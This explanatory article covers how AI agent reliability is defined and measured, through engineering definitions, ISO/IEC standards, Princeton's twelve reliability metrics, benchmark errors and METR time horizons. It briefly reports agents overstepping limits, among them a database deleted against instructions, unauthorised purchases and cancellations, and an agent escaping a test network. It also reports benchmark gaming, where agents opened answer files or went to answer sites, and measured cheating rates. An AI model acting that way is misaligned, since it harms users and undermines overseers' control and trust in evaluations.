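# Measuring the reliability of AI systems and specifying it in risk management

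## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

In engineering, reliability is a system's ability to do what people require of it, without failing, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and software have long quantified it, for example as failures per million hours. Researchers began applying the concept to artificial intelligence only recently. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) found little work that formally defined the reliability of AI systems. Work on the reliability of AI agents is newer still. An agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that uses software tools to do things such as look up records, send messages and move money.

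Agents can pass their makers' tests and then fail in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases, including Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database despite instructions forbidding it and OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase without the user's confirmation. It also cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

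Suppose an airline's AI service agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. The airline counts a request as a failure if it ends in a wrong amount or in a change that nobody authorised. The agent fails 100 times a month at 99% reliability and 10 times at 99.9%, so a difference of 0.9 percentage points amounts to 90 failures a month.

### The definition and its quantities

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, defines reliability in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions" (*reliability*, 2015). The interval can be measured in calendar time, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is stated. For AI, Hong and colleagues suggest the number of calls to an algorithm, or miles for a self-driving car. For the airline agent,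 the obvious unit is the request.

Reliability can also be a number. Electropedia's *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015) defines it as the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂, written R(t₁, t₂). When t₁ = 0, this becomes the reliability function R(t), the probability that the system reaches time t without a failure. The system is usually assumed to work at the start, so R(0) = 1, and R(t) can only stay level or fall after that.

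The hazard rate λ(t) measures how steeply it falls. If T is the moment of the first failure and f(t) its probability density, then

λ(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t < T ≤ t + Δt | T > t) / Δt = f(t) / R(t).

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of that interval. Electropedia lists "force of mortality" as another name for it, and it is similar to a death rate among people who are still alive. According to the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), when the hazard rate is a constant λ, R(t) = e^(−λt) and the mean time to failure is 1/λ.

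Most software services keep running after a failure. An agent that pays out the wrong amount takes the next request a minute later. For such systems, engineers count failures per unit of use or report the inverse, the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is again 1/λ if the failure rate is constant.

Other systems have work to do only when somebody asks. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in the glossary of the drilling contractors' association, separates failures that depend on time from failures that depend on demand. The figure for demand is a probability of failure on demand, p. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance that n requests in a row succeed is

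R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn) for small p,

which is the constant-hazard law with requests in place of hours. Independence is a generous assumption here, since one outdated fare table can spoil a whole afternoon of refunds. With that caution, and with even traffic over a 30-day month, the airline's two figures translate as follows.

| Quantity | 99% per request | 99.9% per request |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.01 | 0.001 |
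| Expected failures a month | 100 | 10 |
| Mean requests between failures | 100 | 1,000 |
| Mean time between failures | 7.2 hours | 3 days |
| Chance of a day with no failure (333 requests) | 3.5% | 72% |
| Chance of a month with no failure | practically nil | about 1 in 22,000 |

Availability is a separate quantity. Electropedia's entry for *availability* defines it as the ability to be in a state to perform as required, and its entry for *availability factor* (2017) expresses it as up time divided by total time. For online services, availability in practice means the share of time in which the service responds at all, whether or not its answers are right. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) applied failure rate and mean time between failures to AI services, using status data from platforms such as OpenAI's.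 Such data can show when a service went down, but time in which the service responds promptly with a wrong refund still counts as up time.

### Failure, envelope and evidence

Nobody can check the claim "Our agent is 99.9% reliable" as it stands. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. They draw these as the corners of a "reliability triangle". Changing any of the three changes the percentage, even if the agent stays the same.

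An AI system's measured reliability depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose that in one month the agent handles 10,000 cases. It pays the wrong amount in 10 of them, and in 40 others it pays the right amount but misstates the fare rules to the passenger. Under the airline's definition, which counts only wrong amounts, the agent is 99.9% reliable. If the airline also counts misstatements as failures, the same log gives 99.5%. Failure is harder to define when the system's job is broader. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) traces how the "intended function" has grown from predictable operation, in classical software, to reasoning, adapting and safely pursuing goals, in agents. The airline can count wrong amounts because it has a ledger to check them against, but nobody can count failures against a function as loosely defined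 as that.

Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, including privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. For systems that generate written reasoning, they also count a right answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, and stopping to ask for human review as a success when the reasoning lacks support. Both rules are open to objection. As they warn, a model may write its reasoning after reaching its answer, so faults in the text may reveal little about how it got there. An agent that sends every refund request to a clerk would make no errors, but it would not be performing as required, so an airline that adopts the second rule should also cap the share of requests the agent may hand over.

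The envelope matters because a system's record on single-passenger tickets in a quiet month is a poor guide to how it will handle group bookings in the week that a storm grounds the fleet. Pan and colleagues count both tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards as evidence, but treat them as valid only while the conditions stay materially the same.

A failure count can mislead when one of these pieces is missing, as tests of self-driving cars show. Companies that test such cars in California must report disengagements, the moments when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 disengagements that occurred at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had the most, 224, and Zoox had only 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). The raw counts put the two companies in the wrong order because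 they leave out exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. Defining failures as disengagements also misses cases where a car does something dangerous and the human driver fails to take over.

Collections of AI accidents have the same gap. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 reports in the AI Incident Database and judged 72 of them to be related to reliability, including 29 that involved deaths or injuries. These incidents are a good reason to care about reliability, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody recorded how much the systems were used.

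### Reliability and its neighbours

*Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. An airline's agent can compute every refund to the cent but also cancel the passenger's return flight one time in a hundred. Its refund amounts are perfectly accurate, but it is only 99% reliable. An average accuracy score also doesn't show the pattern of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues contrast an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks with one that fails at random at the same rate. If the airline's agent always goes wrong on tickets bought with loyalty points, staff can stop giving it those tickets, but they can't avoid random errors this way.

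Capability is what a system can do at all, and it does not guarantee reliability. Replit's assistant could build working software, but it also deleted the database. Conversely, a thirty-line script that refunds fully refundable tickets and rejects everything else has almost no capability, yet it may run for years without failing at that task. Rabanser and colleagues call their dimensions of reliability independent of raw capability. This is right for measurement, since a capability score cannot replace a reliability figure. In practice the two are still related, because an agent that cannot interpret a fare rule will not apply it reliably.

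Robustness, in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, is the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances. Suppose the airline's agent fails once in a thousand requests until a supplier reorders the columns in the booking database, and then fails constantly. If the envelope specified the old column order, the reliability claim was true even though the agent was not robust. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong, in every language and however the passenger phrases the request, is robust but unreliable.

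Safety depends on how bad the failures are. An agent that crashes on a third of its requests and leaves them to a clerk is very unreliable and fairly harmless. If another fails once in 10,000 requests, but that one failure wipes the booking records, its reliability figure is excellent and no airline should run it. Pan and colleagues put the point in a formula:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

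that is, the chance of a violation times its average severity when one occurs. Even this product can mislead when most failures are trivial and a few are ruinous, and for that reason Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and report it separately. Older industries set the permitted rate by the consequence. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic errors is one per billion flight hours, and the safety integrity levels of industrial control systems follow similar logic.

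Trustworthiness is the broadest of these terms. ISO/IEC define it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and list reliability among fifteen example characteristics, including privacy and accountability. If an airline's agent ran for a year without a failure but the airline kept no records, the agent would have been reliable but not trustworthy, because nobody could verify its performance. A drafting tool known to be wrong one time in ten can be trustworthy despite being unreliable, if it meets the expectations of people who wanted only a draft. Trust is a state of the person who relies on the system, not a property of the system.

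Even the standards bodies do not draw these distinctions consistently. ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new technical specification, excludes the factual correctness, safety and robustness of outputs from reliability assessment. Yet it cites an existing ISO/IEC quality model, ISO/IEC 25059, in which robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability. Excluding correctness makes sense if the failure log contains only crashes and interruptions, but not for the airline, where a wrong amount is a failure by definition.

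### Two definitions in the ISO/IEC standards

Part of the confusion comes from two competing definitions of reliability. The trustworthiness vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, contains both, as does its Japanese edition, the Japanese Standards Association's *トラストワージネス－用語*. The entry for systems follows the engineering definition almost word for word, defining reliability as performance as required, without failure, for a given time, under given conditions. The much shorter entry for cybersecurity defines it as the property of consistent intended behaviour and results.

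ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary for AI, uses the cybersecurity wording. Electropedia's entry for *reliability, &lt;Internet of Things&gt;* (2020) uses the same phrase and cites ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. So the AI standard appears to have taken its definition of reliability from information security, even though one from reliability engineering was available.

The shorter wording doesn't mention failure, a time interval or conditions, and without these reliability can't be expressed as a number. An agent that fails 100 times a month and one that fails 10 times might both pass as "consistent". The wording does usefully cover repeatability, since a passenger who submits the same request twice should get the same refund. But an agent that underpays every passenger by $10 is also consistent. Only the word "intended" excludes it, and the definition doesn't specify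 whose intention counts. A later clause of the standard, as paraphrased in the 2024 proposal, adds that predictions and decisions should be consistently correct during operation, but leaves open for how long and under what conditions.

An early outline of the new specification, posted online by the Bureau of Indian Standards, seems intended to address this difficulty. It keeps the ISO/IEC 22989 definition and adds a separate term, "reliability level", for failure-free operation over a specified period. This restores most of what the borrowed wording left out. The specification was still at the working-draft stage at ISO/IEC on 27 May 2026, so it is some way off. In the meantime, the systems definition in TS 5723 is more useful for writing requirements.

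### The deployed system is the object

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines an AI system and a model separately. An AI system is an engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined objectives, and a model is a representation of something such as a process or data. Reliability is a property of the system. The airline's system consists of the model, its prompts, the refund tool, the stored memory of earlier conversations, the permissions on the booking database and the clerks who check the agent's work.

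Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds in a month and gets 100 wrong, and a clerk catches 60 of those errors before the money goes out. The agent alone is 99% reliable, but the system that includes the clerk has failed only 40 times, so it is 99.6% reliable. The model is the same in both cases, and the airline could not get either number from a developer's figure for the model alone.

A system can also fail when no single part has clearly broken. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, even though each step looked normal. For the same reason, they argue, evidence from one configuration may not apply to the next. They want a record of any change to a prompt, tool or workflow, and a new test of whatever the change affects.

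The human part of the system can also go out of date. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that people learn over time where a system is weak, and that this knowledge can still reflect the old version after an update. Relevant updates include new models and changes to data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures. For example, the airline's clerk may have learned to check currency conversions closely. An update then fixes the conversions but introduces mistakes with partly used tickets. The agent may now make fewer errors than before, say 80 a month, but if the clerk catches only 20 of them, the system fails 60 times a month, up from 40.

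### Four levels of failure

Since so many parts can contribute, Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels according to where they arise.

Level 1 is the failure of a technical component: the model, the data, document retrieval or the servers. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal decided the resulting dispute in 2024. Pan and colleagues class the incident as mainly Level 1. Controls at this level are familiar, such as checking answers against their sources and monitoring the data for drift.

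At Level 2, the individual outputs look plausible, but the operational loop, the repeated cycle of reading, planning and acting, goes wrong. For example, the airline's agent orders a refund and the payment system times out, although the money has gone through. The agent then orders the same correct amount again without checking whether the first payment succeeded, so the passenger receives the refund twice.

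Level 3 concerns conduct, meaning actions that exceed the agent's authority or break rules on matters such as privacy and honesty. For example, a passenger asks for a refund on the outbound flight, and the agent also cancels the return flight. Nobody authorised the second cancellation, even though every check in the loop may have run as designed. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while limiting its access like an untrusted account's. They recommend enforcing these limits with permissions and independent gates, because an instruction in a prompt does not block an action.

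Level 4 covers networks of agents and how they are governed. Suppose one agent summarises each request for a second agent, which makes the payment, and one summary omits that a travel agency has already refunded half the fare. A third agent checks the payment against the same summary, so it cannot catch the error and approves the payment. A second opinion from the same model would also be less useful than it seems, since Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on one model tended to fail together.

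The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Pan and colleagues assign one type of incident, in which agents under cybersecurity testing reached real systems, to all four levels. They put the agent's discovery of a way out of the test network at Level 1, where it is an odd fit with wrong predictions and slow servers. The levels are more useful for finding causes than for counting failures. A double refund is one failure in the airline's monthly total, however many levels contributed to it, but fixing it may require changes at each of them.

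## How is the reliability of AI agents measured?

Most tests of AI agents report only the share of tasks the agent completed. Two agents with the same score can behave very differently. Suppose an airline tests two agents and each completes 90% of its requests. The erratic agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every request. The patchy agent always fails on the one request in ten that involves a ticket bought with loyalty points, and always succeeds on the rest. If every passenger asks once, the airline should expect the same number of failures from either agent. Staff can keep loyalty-point tickets away from the patchy agent. With the erratic agent, a second attempt would usually work, provided somebody noticed that the first had failed.

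Testers can tell the two agents apart by repeating each request. They commonly report two figures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

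| | Erratic agent | Patchy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

pass@5 makes the erratic agent look almost perfect. That would be fair for an agent that writes programs, if a test suite can pick out the one that works. It is the wrong score for refunds, because an airline cannot make five payments and keep the best. pass^5 is much harsher, since the erratic agent gets through five identical requests without a mistake only 59% of the time.

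These two agents are the extreme cases. If an agent's mean success rate is 90%, its pass^5 must be between 59% (0.9⁵) and 90%, so the success rate alone leaves pass^5 uncertain by 31 percentage points.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton released a much larger set of measures in February 2026 and revised it in June for ICML, a machine-learning conference. They sort twelve metrics into four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety). They found that these dimensions recur in the standards of aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

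Outcome consistency, the last row of the table above, measures whether repeated runs of a task end the same way. If p̂ₜ is the share of successful runs on task t, and there are T tasks,

C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task scores 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1, because the metric is meant to capture repeatability separately from success. Using few runs inflates the score. With K runs, the expected score on a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the agent's probability of success. Over five runs, the erratic agent would average 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.20 instead of 0.

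The February version of this formula contained a mistake, which the group explains on its dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The formula used an estimate of variance that was too large by a factor of K/(K − 1). As a result, any task on which the runs disagreed got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 for the task instead of 0.36. Outcome-consistency figures quoted from the early version therefore show only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, and are lower than the corrected figures.

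The other three consistency metrics concern how the agent reached its result. One compares the mix of actions in different runs. Another compares the order of those actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. The third measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs.

Each robustness metric is a ratio:

R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, 1).

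The changes are paraphrased instructions, a reformatted environment (with renamed database fields, for example) and injected faults such as timeouts. The ratio is the same for equal proportional losses, so an agent whose success rate drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 20% to 18%, even though the first adds nine failures per hundred requests and the second adds two.

For predictability, the testers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100, once it has finished the task. Calibration is the agreement between these statements and the observed share of successes. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, the testers sort the N answers by stated confidence into ten bins of equal width and compute

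P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b / N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where bin b holds n_b answers with success rate ȳ_b and average confidence c̄_b. Statisticians call the sum the expected calibration error. Discrimination is the ability of the confidence score to separate successes from failures. Its metric, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score responds to both properties:

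P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the stated confidence and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

A change that worsens an agent's calibration can improve its discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of requests and reports 90% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't help tell successes from failures. If it instead reports 99% on every success and 50% on every failure, its calibration drops to 0.94, since half of the answers it gave at 50% should have been right and none were. Its discrimination rises to 1, and the airline could catch every error by sending any request with less than 90% confidence to a clerk. The Brier score rises from 0.91 to 0.97.

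For safety, OpenAI's model GPT-4o reads the record of each run, looks for breaches of written rules and rates their severity. The rules for airline tasks forbid, among other things, unauthorised cancellations and wrong refund amounts. S_comp is the share of tasks without a breach. S_harm is one minus the average severity among the tasks that had one, where a low-severity breach weighs 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Then

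R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is left out because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, but the safety score hides them too. An agent that wipes the booking records in one task out of a hundred scores 0.99 on safety, and so does an agent that commits a trivial breach in four tasks out of a hundred. An airline would need the count of severe breaches to tell the two agents apart.

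### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which most people can answer with some browsing, file reading and arithmetic. An answer is correct if it matches the stored one. They also used 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench, set at a simulated airline. A language model plays the passenger while the agent queries and edits a booking database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, so an agent that fixed the booking but misinformed the passenger about the fare rules would pass.

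The published protocol had each model attempt each task five times under ordinary conditions. The testers then used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of every instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, they injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2, or changed the format of dates, field names and responses. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero where the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel hardware and the load on the provider's servers. On τ-bench, some may also have come from the simulated passenger. The testers warn that agents running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than those they tested.

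In late November 2026 the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents, so these results describe models at least six months old.

### What the agents did

Accuracy rose much faster than the reliability score. Princeton University found that, on average across both benchmarks, the least accurate agent scored 16.7% for accuracy and 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate scored 80.0% and 0.85.

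Two model upgrades can be examined more closely. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google gives the figures for the Gemini Flash models on GAIA. The university's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give those for OpenAI's models on the airline tasks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash (GAIA) | GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 (τ-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% → 79.2% | 60.3% → 79.5% |
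| Outcome consistency | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.795 → 0.829 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.754 → 0.815 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.872 → 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.728 → 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.567 → 0.720 |
| Overall reliability | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.89 |

The OpenAI figures appear to rest on three runs per task, not five, because GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. If so, GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and had mixed results on 6, while GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 and had mixed results on 5. The upgrade therefore mostly turned tasks that the agent always failed into tasks that it always completed, and the number with mixed results barely changed. GPT-5.5 is also much closer to the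 patchy agent than to the erratic one, because with a 79.5% chance of success on every task it would have completed only about 13 of the 26 three times in a row.

GPT-5.5 is less consistent on open-ended tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* page gives it 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Across all 15 agents, the mix of actions varied less between runs than their order did, with average consistency scores of 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and 0.58 to 0.78 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents choose similar kinds of action each time but lack a stable plan for when to take them.

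They also report that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task. Part of this pattern arises because a model gets full marks for consistency when it fails a task on every run. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed 20.5% of the airline tasks. Its outcome consistency in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is nevertheless 0.761, only slightly below that of GPT-5.2, which completed three times as many tasks.

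Twelve of the 15 agents coped well with injected faults, averaging at least 0.95. But the test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, after the program injects a fault, it retries the call itself up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about four tasks out of five. The airline can therefore learn little from these scores about how an agent would perform if the payment system were down for an afternoon.

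Paraphrasing caused more failures, especially on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% of its successes on GAIA and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. However, the rewording did not always preserve a question's difficulty. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, which removes the first step of the reasoning. If other paraphrases left out information instead, the agents would appear more sensitive to wording than they are.

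Calibration has improved in recent models, with Anthropic's doing best. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. In the table, the confidence scores of Google's newer Flash model match its overall success rate better than the older model's do, but they are worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Its discrimination score is 0.57, so its confidence scores would hardly help anyone decide which answers to check.

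Some of the progress in predictability is also just progress in accuracy. A program that reported 79.5% confidence in every airline case, matching GPT-5.5's average success rate, would get a Brier score of 0.837, where higher is better. GPT-5.5 itself scored 0.844. A program that always reported GPT-5.2's average success rate would score 0.761, which is better than the 0.695 that GPT-5.2 got with its own confidence statements.

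Recent models break fewer rules. GPT-4o detected no breach in 94% of GPT-5.5's airline runs, compared with 36% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach for every model.

### Is reliability more than capability?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current models need a separate reliability score, because two models with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability, as the patchy and erratic agents do. They accept that a model capable enough to be right every time would not need one, but current models are far from that.

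The objection is stronger for outcome consistency than for robustness or discrimination. An agent with average success a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An airline that insists on 99% accuracy will therefore learn very little from this metric. But an agent with 99% accuracy can still fail badly when a supplier renames a column, and its hundred monthly failures are far more expensive if nobody can tell which requests they were.

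I think the objection points to a bigger problem with the word "reliability".

Under the engineering definition, reliability means performing as required, so an agent that cuts its failures from 40% of tasks to 20% has become much more reliable, no matter how repeatable its remaining failures are. The Princeton score excludes accuracy by design. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent that answers 25.7% of the questions correctly has a reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers 76.2%. An agent that failed every task and reported zero confidence each time would get perfect marks on outcome consistency and the Brier score.

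Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics a working operationalisation of reliability. They say that the classical definition does not yet transfer to agents, which have no agreed definition of failure, no known mix of demands and no fixed operating conditions. That is true of agents in general, but all three are defined in a benchmark, or at an airline that has written them down. In those settings, the plain failure rate is a good measure of reliability. The finding that reliability has barely improved is better stated more narrowly. Agents succeed far more often than they did, but they have made smaller gains in repeatability, robustness and flagging their own mistakes.

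Even the size of that gap depends on the scale. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA rose by 32.5 points and the reliability score by only 10. Reliability still lags, but by less, when improvement is measured relative to how far each score was from perfect, since failures fell by 61% and the shortfall in reliability by 38%.

Another objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't offer the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can reweight or drop any metric that does not suit them. This is reasonable, but changing the weights makes the overall score hard to interpret. By default, two ninths of the score depends on whether the agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, and the airline doesn't count variation in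 either as a failure. The ranking of agents also depends on the weights. On the dashboard's averages, the agent with the highest overall score has an accuracy of 74.6%. Ranking by consistency alone puts an agent with 79.0% accuracy first, and ranking by robustness alone puts one with 50.3% first. An airline choosing an agent would do better to pick the two or three metrics that matter to it and ignore the overall score.

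### Judges, scaffolds and answer keys

The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and Rabanser and colleagues leave human validation to future work. The scoring formula is also lenient. GPT-4o rates the severity of each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high, with exposure of personal data as an example. The formula treats that range as medium and gives it half weight. It treats ratings from 3.5 to 5.5 as low, though the instructions call them medium. Their claim that most violations are of low to moderate severity depends partly on this relabelling.

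Each benchmark also used a single scaffold, the program that passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. The choice of scaffold can matter more than a change of model. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports the model's accuracy on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, with three scaffolds. Accuracy was 33.33% with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA, 42.22% with CORE-Agent, and 77.78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. After correcting the grading by hand, Princeton University put the Claude Code result at 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved. Nobody has published the twelve reliability metrics for the same comparison. Still, if a scaffold can more than double a model's accuracy, the reliability scores should not be read as properties of the model alone.

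A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some keys contained the wrong passenger details, some required cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks asked for changes to flights on dates that had already passed. An agent that followed the policy could fail such a task every time.

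Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5.2's scores substantially. On an earlier version of the dashboard, the model at its highest reasoning setting completed 51.6% of all 50 tasks (Princeton University, *Benchmark* page for the original set) and 67.7% of the 26 verified ones (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). Its calibration rose from 0.676 on the full set (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*) to 0.810 on the verified tasks, and its discrimination rose from 0.623 to 0.747. Both were lower on the full set because an agent that solves a task and confidently says so looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Removing the bad tasks was clearly right, but it left a sample so small that each task is worth almost four percentage points.

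Agents could find the answers to GAIA tasks. When the group audited its GAIA scaffold, it found the file with the correct answer in a folder the agent could open. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases agents went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The group closed these routes before publishing its final results, and Princeton University describes the fixes. The group also repaired a missing software component that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Left unrepaired, this fault would have raised outcome consistency, because the agent would have failed those tasks every time.

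### Counting one kind of failure

Other testers count a single kind of failure instead of calculating a composite score. The result is easier to interpret, as long as the reader knows what it is a share of.

One such failure is guessing. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that GPT-5.5 has trouble distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, from November 2026, reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from the month before, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

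GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, when it should have admitted that it did not know the answer. This rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so a low rate does not guarantee few wrong answers. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions, while a model that knows only 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%. An airline that wants to know how often passengers will hear something false needs the rate over all questions. The rate over missed questions is more useful for deciding whether to believe the agent when it does answer.

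Gray Swan, a security startup, measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 25 scenarios. The cheating rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent that handles routine refunds may have far fewer opportunities to cheat, or different ones.

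GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate of the four models above and the lowest cheating rate of the five. These results are compatible because the rates measure different failures and use different denominators. Neither could substitute for a refund agent's failure rate per request.

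## What happens to reliability when tasks get longer or systems gain more parts?

Agents fail more often on long jobs, such as rebooking a tour group of forty after a cancelled flight, than on short ones, such as issuing a refund. To rebook the group, an agent has to look up fares, match passports, reserve seats and issue tickets, and one mistake can spoil the result. The best-known measurements of this difference come from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models.

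### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure the agent's own running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

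To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who work as fast as they can from the same instructions the agents get. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

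Each agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

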